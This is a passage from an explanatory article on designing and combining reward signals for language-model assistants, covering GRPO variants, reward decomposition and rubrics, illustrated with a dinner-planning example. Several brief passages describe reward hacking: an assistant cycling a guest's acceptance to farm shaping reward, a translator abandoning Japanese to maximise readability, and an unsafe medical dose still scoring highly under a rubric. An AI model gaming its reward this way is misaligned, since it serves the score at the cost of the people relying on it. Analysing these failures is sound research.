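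*Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several objectives by building one machine for each and combining them. Combining ten machines with three states each could produce 59,049 joint states, although the method leaves out those that can never occur. The machines also let the algorithm learn more from each action. After one invitation email, for example, it can work out the reward for that email both with and without a confirmed restaurant, and learn from both. This consistently sped up learning in the paper's experiments, which used simple artificial tasks.

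Order is even easier to account for in an end-of-task reward, because a judge who can read the assistant's messages can compare the date of the restaurant's confirmation with the date of the first invitation.

Abel and Ho list eleven ways to represent a goal. They classify eight of them, including constraints, strict priorities and logical formulas about time, as more expressive than Markov rewards. Markov rewards remain standard partly because efficient planning and learning algorithms exist for them.

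### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton propose that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. Their hypothesis doesn't address whether rewards can express every goal. In "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues agree that the hypothesis may be true of some abilities, such as imitation, but object to the assumption that the reward is a single number. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton had already told them, after a talk in 2015, that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

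Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weights can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose one dinner scores 1 for food and 0 for affordability, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced dinner always gets 0.4 and one of the other two always gets at least 0.5, so the balanced dinner never wins, although many hosts would choose it. This is a good objection to weighted sums, but other formulas put the balanced dinner first and still produce one number. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept this but object that the agent may then have to wait until the end for any reward, and that to choose well in the meantime it needs to track how it is doing on each objective.

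The two sides also disagree about which problem is more general. Silver and colleagues say that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would cover special cases such as multiple objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the single reward is the special case, because a single number is a list with one entry. A method for lists can therefore handle one number, whereas turning a list into one number loses information. Both arguments seem right under different conditions. If we know in advance how the host trades off food against cost, we can compute the number and need only an agent that maximises it. Otherwise, keeping the list lets us decide on the trade-off later.

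The choice between one reward and several matters most when priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car with one reward for speed, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes expensive, the car needs a new reward and more training. An agent with separate rewards could learn good policies for many trade-offs in advance and switch between them immediately. This argument for separate rewards is weaker for an assistant built on a language model, which reads the host's priorities in the request. Its training can include hosts with many budgets and tastes, each scoring dinners with a single number. Such an assistant might adapt to a budget cut without retraining, at least if the new budget resembles those it was trained on.

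Researchers also dispute whether a single reward can describe what animals pursue. Vamplew and colleagues argue that it can't combine hunger, thirst and pain, because pain demands an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a reward can depend on the animal's condition, so changing priorities alone don't rule out a single number. They have a stronger case that animals don't in fact have a single reward, since evolution selects for reproduction but produces animals with many separate drives.

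Silver and colleagues suggest that even a simple reward could produce general intelligence in a rich environment. An agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects might learn about tides, persuade people to help and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses all available resources to make paperclips. They argue for separate objectives for safety and ethics. Separate objectives would help only if the designer thought of the right ones, and a designer who did could also include them in a single score.

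A commenter on the blog post asked what the approach adds beyond splitting the reward into channels. The reply was that a single reward is harder to specify and adapt, and makes the best trade-off harder to learn. These are serious practical drawbacks, but they don't rule out a suitable single number.

### Writing the number down and learning from it

The McGill University lecture *Reward is Enough*, about the paper of the same name, cites Abel and colleagues for the claim that coming up with the right reward function is sometimes "surprisingly easy". They did find efficient algorithms that construct a Markov reward for a task whenever one exists, but the algorithms need a complete model of the environment and an explicit statement of the task, such as a list of every acceptable policy. This limits their use for arranging an event, because a host who could supply both would have little need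 for an assistant.

Asking about gambles would also be slow. With four concerns and five levels for each, there are 5⁴ = 625 kinds of dinner, and the host would have to give a break-even probability for all but the best and the worst. Few people could say whether their break-even probability was 0.85 or 0.9. Psychologists have also found that human choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues respond that a person's goals are distinct from their behaviour. This defends the claim that a reward exists, but it doesn't help anyone who has to infer the goal from the host's answers.

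*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) offers a more manageable procedure. The designer lists the objectives of a task, works back to the more fundamental ones behind them, and chooses a small set of measurable outcomes. The procedure then fits weights for those outcomes to the preferences people express. It produces a range of weights instead of a single set, and two sets within that range can rank all the dinners the host has compared in the same order but rank a new dinner differently.

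Even a reward that defines a task correctly may not help an agent learn it. Abel and colleagues distinguish between defining a task and leaving "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Abel and Ho discuss a 1999 result on adding such crumbs without changing the best policy. The agent must lose the extra reward when it loses the progress. For example, an assistant could earn 0.01 for each guest who accepts and lose 0.01 for each who cancels, as long as the final score deducts whatever remains of this extra reward. Without the penalty for cancellations, the assistant could gain reward by persuading the same guest to accept, cancel and accept again.

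A single number also doesn't show why a result is bad. The plain average of the scores for the four concerns is 0.70 for both Plan B, which is decent on all of them, and Plan C, which is excellent apart from its cost. An assistant that receives only the 0.70 can't tell whether it should improve everything a little or find a cheaper restaurant.

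## Splitting the reward into separate concerns

Someone has to score a dinner's attendance, food, venue and cost before averaging them, so the assistant could learn from the four separate scores instead of the average.

A designer can split only the reward, so that a single assistant arranges the whole dinner and gets a component reward for each concern. The designer can also split the learner, so that one sub-agent learns from the venue score, another from the food score, and a separate program combines their advice into a decision. Splitting the learner can greatly speed up learning, but it can also produce a failure that a single learner would avoid.

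### One assistant with several rewards

Developers who train a language model on several rewards usually add them up and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose an assistant makes two attempts at a task with two pass-or-fail checks, and one attempt fails both. The other attempt gets the same advantage whether it passes one check or two, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. Their method, GDPO, calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds the advantages, so passing both checks earns twice the advantage of passing one.

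Liu and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics, programming and calling software tools, and GDPO did better on all three. On problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3%. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train an agent that searches for information before answering a question.

If we treat the three plans for the retirement dinner as one group of attempts, the two methods give these advantages:

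| | GRPO on the average score | Separate advantages, added |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A (no safe dish) | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| Plan B (decent throughout) | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Plan C (far over budget) | −0.7 | +1.0 |

GDPO also rescales the totals across a larger batch, which doesn't change their order. It distinguishes Plan B from Plan C but ranks Plan C first, because it divides each concern's scores by their spread. This makes all four concerns count equally within the group, however much their scores differ. Attendance varies only from 0.7 to 1.0 while cost varies from 0.0 to 0.9, so Plan B loses about as much for slightly lower attendance as Plan C loses for breaking the budget. A host who prefers Plan B would have to correct for this with weights.

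Separate advantages can also cancel out. Suppose two dinners pass only on food and a third passes only on cost. GRPO provides no training signal for this group because their total rewards are equal. Liu and colleagues give an example with the same structure and write that GDPO would yield non-zero advantages. The advantages for each reward are non-zero, but with equal weights, each attempt's two advantages add up to zero.

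Like GRPO, GDPO gives every word in an attempt the same advantage. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, try to send each reward to the words that it concerns. After the model has written an answer, their method, MRTPO, runs the answer through the model again with and without the information behind one particular check. The more this information changes the model's prediction at a word, the more relevant the word is to that check. The word's share of the advantage is then

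weight = (1 − β) + β × (relevance of this word ÷ average relevance)

where β sets how much of the advantage follows relevance. The weights average 1, so the attempt as a whole gets the same credit as before. In one example, a model wrote a database query that read from a table named "telefone" when the real name was "phone". The penalties fell mainly on that name and on the columns the query selected, while the credit for correct formatting went to the formatting marks.

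The improvements were modest. With the larger of two models that write database queries, average accuracy was 70.9% for GRPO, 71.6% for GDPO and 73.2% for MRTPO. The idea could matter more for an event, which involves many more actions. By the earlier calculation, it takes 128 dinners with each method to detect that phoning restaurants instead of emailing them raises the average score by 0.05. Suppose that phoning improves only the food, raising the food score by 0.2, and that luck affects each of the four concerns independently with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average score then varies by 0.2, as before, but judging phone calls by the food score alone takes only

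n = 2 × (2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2)² = 32

dinners with each method. The shortcut is safe only if phoning has no effect on the other concerns. If it also leads the assistant to more expensive restaurants, the food score will hide the damage. Zhai and colleagues tested short answers that a program could check, and it's unclear whether their method could find the emails that decided how a dinner tasted three weeks later.

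### One sub-agent for each concern

A Microsoft team in Montreal split the learner as well as the reward, and tested the idea on simple games. *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between a performance objective, which specifies the behaviour people want, and a learning objective, which is the feedback that changes the agent. A single reward function often serves as both, but the feedback can differ from the performance objective if it leads to good behaviour and is easier to learn from.

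Their first example is a robot that has to collect several fruits as quickly as possible on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. If the robot gets one reward when it has collected everything, it has to learn about every combination of positions. There are 100 possible positions for the robot and 100 for each of n fruits, so the number of situations is

100 × 100ⁿ = 10²ⁿ⁺²

With five fruits, there are a trillion possible situations. Each fruit can instead have its own sub-agent, which gets a reward only when the robot eats that fruit. A sub-agent can ignore the other fruits, so it only has to learn about 100 × 100 = 10,000 situations, and the five together have 50,000. They can all learn at once from the same moves. An aggregator then combines their advice, for example by always sending the robot to the nearest fruit. This should find a reasonable route, though it may not be the shortest.

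Sub-agents can also send each other requests. In the game Catch, a player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Van Seijen and colleagues used one sub-agent that saw the whole screen and suggested a direction every other step, and another that saw only the area around the paddle and controlled it. On the largest screen, this pair learned to play well within 200 rounds of training, while a single agent had learned almost nothing after 800. A Microsoft Research blog post about the work, *Decomposing tasks like humans*, reports that the pair learned to play optimally three times as fast in another comparison.

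The sub-agent controlling the paddle got an extra reward for following suggestions. When that reward was set to 0, the sub-agent ignored the suggestions and missed distant balls. At 2, it followed them even when they made the paddle overshoot. At 0.1, it caught the ball almost every time. A catering sub-agent would need a similar balance between pleasing the guests and following instructions about the budget.

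The team also built Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man in which the player gets 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. The game has about 10²⁸ situations. Each possible fruit had a sub-agent that had to learn about 76 situations, and each of the two ghosts had one that had to learn about 5,776. The system came very close to the best possible score, and several agents that learned the whole game at once did considerably worse.

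### Hybrid Reward Architecture

The same team then put the separate learners into one neural network. The method uses *action values*, also known as Q-values. An action value Q(s, a) is the return that an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows a given policy. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, begin by splitting the reward into a sum of components:

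R = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

The network has a separate output, or head, for each component, and each head learns its own action values. After an action, training moves head k's estimate towards

Rₖ + γ × (the highest Qₖ available in the next situation)

To choose an action, the system adds up the heads and takes the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

In a version of the fruit game, this method clearly outperformed a standard one that used the same network to learn only the total. The team then removed irrelevant information from each head's input, leaving only the player's position and whether that head's fruit was there. This improved the split learner further, but the same change to the network made the standard learner worse.

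For Ms. Pac-Man, each pellet, fruit and ghost had its own reward. The table compares final scores when the game began from its usual start and from random points in a person's game.

| | Usual start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human player | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier AI result for each start | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Standard learner given the objects' positions | 2,423 | 589 |

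The bottom row suggests that knowing where the objects were was not enough. However, the researchers also gave the split system a lot of knowledge about the game, including which objects had separate rewards and what each was worth. At first, training scores rose to about 10,000 and then fell, because when only a few pellets remained, the penalties for ghosts outweighed them and the player couldn't finish the level. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the two sides of the sum.

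### Where to divide the dinner

There are infinitely many ways to split a reward. Van Seijen and colleagues recommend components that each depend mainly on a few facts. For a dinner, somebody must also be able to judge each concern without judging the others, and the concerns must together cover the goal. Our four concerns do unequally well on these tests:

| Concern | Facts it depends on | How someone could judge it |
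|---|---|---|
| Attendance | invitations, date, location | count the guests |
| Food | menu, kitchen, guests' diets | ask the guests and check the kitchen's allergy procedure |
| Venue | building, date, number of guests | visit the room during the dinner |
| Cost | venue, menu, number of guests, all other purchases | add up the bills |

Cost is the easiest concern to judge, but it depends on nearly every other part of the plan. If a hall costs 600 pounds and the caterer charges 35 pounds a head, dinner for 40 uses all of a 2,000-pound budget, and one more guest would exceed it.

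This is only a minor problem if we split only the reward, because whoever scores the finished dinner can look up the menu and the number of guests. But if we also split the learner, a cost sub-agent would have to forecast the bill weeks in advance, which requires predicting what the other sub-agents will do. It could ignore very little, so the split would not simplify its task much.

Van Seijen and colleagues also analyse when sub-agents can learn at the same time without disrupting each other. Independent sub-agents can, such as one that moves a robot left and right and another that moves it up and down. If the dependence runs in one direction, the sub-agents that don't depend on others settle first, and the rest can then adapt to them. If sub-agents depend on each other in a circle, they aren't guaranteed to settle, because every change in one changes the task for the others. But the two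 sub-agents in Catch depended on each other and still learned well.

The dinner has such a circle, because the number of guests determines which rooms are big enough, but the room's location affects how many people come. The caterer needs to know both the number of guests and the location. Human organisers break the circle by making commitments in order. They might assume 40 guests, book a room, send the invitations, and confirm the menu after the replies arrive. An assistant could do the same, but it might pay for a large room when only 25 people accept.

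It's hardest to test whether the concerns cover the goal, since nothing in a list of four scores reveals that a fifth is missing.

### Three venues and an endless wait

Splitting the learner into sub-agents can work very badly when one decision affects several concerns. Suppose the dinner could be held at any of three places, and one sub-agent handles the venue while another handles the food.

| | Venue | Food | Total |
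|---|---|---|---|
| Barn | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Hotel | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Hall | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The hall is the best choice overall. The best venue score and the best food score add up to 1.9, but no place offers both. Now suppose that the assistant can also wait a day, which costs each concern 0.05 and leaves the same three options. If the sub-agents learn from the formula for head k above, with γ = 1, each one values waiting as if it could choose its own favourite tomorrow:

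venue: 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.95

food: 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85

Waiting therefore appears to be worth 1.8, while booking the hall is worth 1.4, so the assistant waits. The calculation is the same every day, so the assistant never books anything. Waiting would look worse than booking the hall only if each day of delay reduced each concern's reward by more than 0.25. A deadline would help a little. If the assistant had to book within ten days, it would wait ten times and then book the hall, for a total of 0.4 instead of 1.4.

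In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call a situation like this an *attractor*. They trace it to adding up separate maxima instead of finding the maximum of the sum, which overestimates the value of any situation where the sub-agents disagree. This also happened in one version of Pac-Boy with γ = 0.9, where the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close.

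With γ = 0.4, the player gave distant fruits little weight and performed almost perfectly. If our assistant discounted future rewards instead of receiving a daily penalty, it would wait whenever γ × 1.9 exceeded 1.4, that is, whenever γ was above about 0.74. Lowering γ to 0.7 a day would end the waiting, but a dinner three weeks away would then count for less than a thousandth of its value.

Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already described a better solution in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each sub-agent reports a value for every action, and an arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. They found that this leads to the best overall policy if the sub-agents learn with the Sarsa algorithm, but not if they learn with Q-learning, the method that caused the endless wait. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, explain that Q-learning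 assumes a sub-agent will choose every future action itself, whereas Sarsa uses the action that the whole system actually takes.

With Sarsa, the sub-agents might still begin by valuing waiting at 1.8, so the assistant would wait. But the next action would be to wait again, not to book the barn or the hotel. If each update fully replaced the old estimate, the value of waiting would fall by 0.1 each time until it dropped below 1.4, and the assistant would then book the hall. From then on, waiting means getting the hall a day later:

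(0.7 − 0.05) + (0.7 − 0.05) = 1.3

This is less than 1.4, so the assistant books the hall at once.

The drawback is that each sub-agent needs to know more. To predict that the assistant will book the hall, the food sub-agent has to know the venue scores, which it was supposed to ignore. Laroche and colleagues proved that valuing the policy the assistant follows gives the best result when every sub-agent sees the whole situation. The proof does not apply when sub-agents see only part of it, but the method still learned a near-optimal policy in Pac-Boy.

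Another option is to value each action as if all later actions will be random. This is easy to learn and prevents the endless wait, since waiting is then worth only about 1.1. The Ms. Pac-Man system used this method. But it makes an agent too cautious wherever a random next step would be dangerous. For example, the assistant might avoid any restaurant that keeps almonds, even if it would always order the safe dish.

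An assistant trained with GRPO on several component rewards doesn't have this problem, because GRPO scores what each attempt did. An attempt that never booked a venue would score badly. A team of language-model agents could still get stuck in a similar way if each one handled one concern and recommended holding out for its preferred venue.

### Finding the cause of a failure

We can also keep a single decision-maker and split only its forecasts. Actor-critic methods train a critic, the value-estimating network that GRPO does without, alongside the network that chooses actions. In 2022 MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the critic a separate output for each component reward. All the outputs estimate values for the same policy, so with weights w₁ to wₘ we have

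Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

and there are no separate maxima to cause an endless wait.

Splitting the reward does not necessarily speed up learning, because the critic has more to predict. A simple version did worse than the ordinary method across eight simulated control tasks and needed two technical changes to match it. MacGlashan and colleagues value the split mainly as a way to find out why an agent fails.

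One of their tests used a simulated spacecraft that gets a reward for landing. They noticed that the forecast for the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown when it should have risen. This happened because the simulator gave the reward many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent observed changed in between. Adding a timer to the agent's observations made the forecasts much more accurate. The problem would have been harder to notice in a forecast of the total reward.

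They also measure each component's *influence*, which is roughly how much the agent's choice would change without it. In the venue example, an assistant that ignored food would book the barn and one that ignored the venue would book the hotel, so both concerns have influence. If parking scored 0.9 at all three places, it would add more to the hall's total than food or the venue does, but it would have no influence.

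Measuring influence helped with a simulated robot that was learning to walk over obstacles. Early in training the robot often stood still, and the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 instead and raised it to 1 as training went on, and the robot learned to walk sooner. An assistant with a heavy penalty for overspending might similarly learn to book nothing, and separate forecasts could show why.

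*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make such adjustments. The model checks how a robot is doing on each component, then picks a rule for setting the weights. The full method improved results by an average of 6.48% over a standard algorithm on six tasks. Part of this gain came from an extra reward that the language model wrote for each task. Without that reward, the average gain was about 4.3%.

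### Reusing parts and changing priorities

Separate learners can be useful beyond the task they were trained for. In Pac-Boy, sub-agents that had first practised avoiding ghosts or collecting fruit separately gave the full system a head start. An assistant could similarly reuse what it has learned about kitchens and allergies when it next arranges a wedding.

Parts from different developers may not work well together, though. Simpkins and Isbell tested a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf, with a separate module for each task. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if another programmer had written it, a system that added up the modules' values performed worse. Their alternative, which learns when to follow each module, was unaffected. But it learns this from a reward for the rabbit's overall success, so somebody still has to express the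 whole goal as one number.

Separate values also make it easy to change priorities. If the host decides that food matters three times as much as the venue, we can recalculate the totals immediately. The barn now scores 1.6, the hall 2.8 and the hotel 3.0, so the assistant should switch to the hotel. Recalculating works well for a single choice between known scores, but MacGlashan and colleagues warn that in a longer task the separate values still describe the old policy. For example, the forecast for food at the hotel might be based on the assistant later choosing the cheap menu, as it did under the old priorities. Finding out how good the food could be would take more training.

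## Putting the component rewards back together

The assistant can arrange only one dinner, so it has to combine the separate scores for attendance, food, venue and cost into a single ranking of plans. The methods in the previous section mostly add the scores up, but other simple rules give different rankings of our three plans.

### Ranking plans A, B and C

Call the four component rewards x₁ to x₄. A *weighted sum* multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results:

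score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

With four weights of 0.25, this is the plain average. Plan A scores highest at 0.75, against 0.70 for each of the others, so the most obvious rule selects the dinner where one guest has nothing safe to eat, because the good venue and low cost make up for it. Weights of 0.35 each for food and cost and 0.15 each for attendance and venue put Plan B first instead.

The *minimum* rule gives each dinner the score of its worst concern, which also favours Plan B. The *product* rule multiplies the scores:

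score = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄

Multiplying the scores is a little less strict than taking the minimum, because a high score on one concern can partly offset a low score on another, but a single zero still makes the whole score zero. Plan B again scores highest. However, Plan C's zero lowers the group's average so far that GRPO gives Plan A an advantage of +0.3, so training on the product would slightly reinforce a dinner with no safe dish.

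A *threshold* rule passes a dinner plan only if every score reaches a floor. A floor of 0.5 passes only Plan B, and a floor of 0.8 passes no plan. If we instead count how many scores reach 0.8, plans A and C get three each and Plan B gets none.

A *strict priority order* ranks dinners by the most important concern and uses the next one only to break ties. Putting food first selects Plan C, and putting cost first selects Plan A. No order selects Plan B, because it isn't the best at anything. Exact ties are rare when scores have several decimal places, so lower-priority concerns hardly ever matter.

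Hosts often talk in terms of *limits*, as in "the best food you can get for 2,000 pounds". The rule is to maximise one concern while keeping others above a floor:

maximise x₁ subject to x₂ ≥ t₂, x₃ ≥ t₃ and so on

If cost must score at least 0.5, maximizing the food score selects Plan B, but maximizing the venue score selects Plan A because food has no minimum score.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
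|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | A |
| Weights of 0.35 for food and cost, 0.15 for the rest | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 | B |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.00 | B |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.00 | B |
| Every score at least 0.5 | fails on food | passes | fails on cost | B |
| Every score at least 0.8 | fails on food | fails on all four | fails on cost | none |
| Food first | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | C |
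| Cost first | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | A |
| Best food with cost at least 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | excluded | B |
| Best venue with cost at least 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | excluded | A |

Some rules fall between the minimum and the sum. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, bend each score before adding it, so that an improvement counts for more when the score is low. One of their formulas replaces x with

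1 − e^(−cx)

where c controls how strongly the curve bends. With c = 1, the averages for our plans are 0.500, 0.503 and 0.455, so Plan B is just ahead. With c = 5 it leads Plan A by 0.97 to 0.90. Smith and colleagues prefer a smooth curve partly because a designer may not know the right threshold in advance, and partly because a strict minimum may become too inflexible with dozens of objectives. They tested their formulas in small grid worlds, including one where an agent has to deliver bottles without dropping any, so we don't know how well they work for anything like a dinner.

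None of these rules can correct a bad component reward. If the food score were the share of guests with something safe to eat, Plan A would score 0.975 on food and win on the average, the minimum and the product. It would also be the only plan to pass the floor of 0.8.

### A compromise that no weights select

We found weights that select Plan B, but some good compromises lose under every set of weights. In an earlier example, three dinners scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on food and affordability, and no weights rank the balanced one first.

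The problem is general. A dinner is *Pareto optimal* if no other dinner is better on one concern without being worse on another, and these dinners make up the Pareto front. All three dinners here are on it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) explains that a weighted sum can't capture points where the front curves inwards. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) reports that 100 runs with weighted sums produced only extreme solutions in a synthetic test with a front of this shape.

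A common alternative is the *Chebyshev* rule, which measures how far each concern falls short of an ideal value and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. If the ideal is 1 and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 0.6 for the balanced dinner and 1 for the other two, so the rule picks the balanced dinner. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the two rules in simple environments. The Chebyshev rule did substantially better on inward-curving fronts but still missed some solutions, and both rules lost some solutions they had found earlier in learning. A method that kept a set of Pareto-optimal options, instead of computing one number, found most of the solutions.

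There is an argument for rejecting the balanced dinner, as the weighted sum does. Tossing a coin between the two extreme dinners gives an expected score of 0.5 on each concern, compared with 0.4 for the balanced dinner. A company that arranges hundreds of dinners and cares only about the averages could sensibly alternate between the extremes. But the host of a single retirement dinner would get either superb food at a ruinous price or a cheap meal that nobody wants.

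If the rule for combining rewards isn't a sum, applying it to each decision separately may not maximise it over the whole episode (*Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, 2022). For example, the minimum is zero until the assistant has found a caterer, so it gives no help in choosing a room. GRPO avoids this problem because it scores complete attempts.

### Why a weight of 25% may not count for a quarter

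A concern's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight, which is why parking had no influence when it scored the same at every venue. A host who gives each concern a weight of 25% may therefore not be giving each a quarter of the influence, though they probably expect to.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a formula for this. In a large group, the correlation between one component reward and the advantage is

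correlation = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) ÷ (σ × σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of that component, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with all the others. If the components are uncorrelated, this simplifies to σᵢ ÷ σ. Suppose food and venue scores are independent, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1. With equal weights, the advantage has a correlation of 0.95 with the food score and 0.32 with the venue score. The venue score would need three times the weight of the food score to have the same influence.

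Our three plans show a more extreme effect. With equal weights, the correlation between the food score and the advantage is −0.96, so GRPO would push the assistant towards worse food, even though food has a positive weight of 25%. This happens because the plan with the worst food also has the best cost score, and cost scores vary more than any others. Three plans are a tiny group, so the effect might disappear with more attempts, but it might also persist because food and cost often conflict in real life.

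Statisticians know this problem from composite indicators, which combine many measures into one ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) criticises the practice of choosing weights as if they measured importance, although practitioners know they don't. In most of the cases it analysed, no set of weights would have given the variables their intended importance.

Ichihara and colleagues show what can happen when one component dominates. They trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and the readability scores varied more. Under ordinary GRPO, one model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. It rewrote a sentence about technology in simpler English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

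Their remedy, like GDPO, uses a separate advantage for each reward. In the translation task, a judge model preferred translations from the model trained this way to those of the untrained model 69% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary GRPO.

For our dinners, though, separate advantages rank Plan B last even with the weights that made it win under a plain sum, which were 0.35 each for food and cost and 0.15 each for attendance and venue. To change that, the weights for food and cost would have to rise to about 0.4 each, leaving 0.1 each for the other two. So the host still has to choose the weights carefully.

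*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summed reward and changes only what GRPO divides it by. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which one component with a large scale can dominate. In the paper's example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total variance. *CorrGRPO* instead divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between components, so a component's scale no longer affects the divisor. It ranks the attempts in a group in the same order as GRPO, so Plan A would still come first, but its advantage would be only about +0.1 instead of +1.4, which seems more appropriate for a lead of 0.75 to 0.70.

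Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a programming model with seven rewards. On the largest, the average pass rate over four benchmarks was 47.3% with GRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 51.5% with their method. On the three smaller models, GRPO and GDPO scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other, which suggests that computing a separate advantage for each reward, as GDPO does, doesn't always help.

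Weights can also fail when one concern is much easier to learn than another. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and to keep its answers short. It learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell at first. Cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, but cutting it to 0.25 clearly did. An assistant might similarly learn to arrange a cheap dinner much more easily than a good one.

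They then added a gate, so that the model earned the brevity reward only if its answer was correct:

reward for brevity = 1 if the answer is short and correct, otherwise 0

With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect once the gate was in place. For the dinner, we could reward a low bill only if the guest with the allergy has a safe dish. That cuts Plan A's average to 0.53 but leaves Plans B and C tied at 0.70, so we would need a second gate to rule out the expensive dinner.

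### Rubrics as rewards

The same questions arise on a larger scale with rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Our table of four concerns is analytic. An atomic rubric for the dinner might have 30 questions, such as whether the kitchen has confirmed its allergy procedure and whether the invitation gives the date.

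Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists to train a model on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a good reference answer to work from, and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers compared two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, a judge model checks each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts:

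reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, models trained with it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained on a judge's rating without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret and control, but potentially brittle.

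The importance labels made surprisingly little difference. In a separate test, the trained model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% when the researchers removed the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. At least by this measure, including a broad list of criteria seems more useful than trying to adjust their weights precisely.

One of their published examples shows how a weighted sum can give an unsafe answer a high score. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe initial dose is about 150. The rubric has seven criteria, and the safe dose is one of the two essential ones. With the weights above, an answer that gives the wrong dose but meets the other six criteria scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. Similarly, if a safe dish for the allergic guest is an essential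 criterion, an assistant could leave it out and more than make up the lost points by meeting four optional criteria, such as providing place cards and a playlist.

### The medical model that wrote too much

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether training exploits this weakness. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria and a weighted sum as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether an answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

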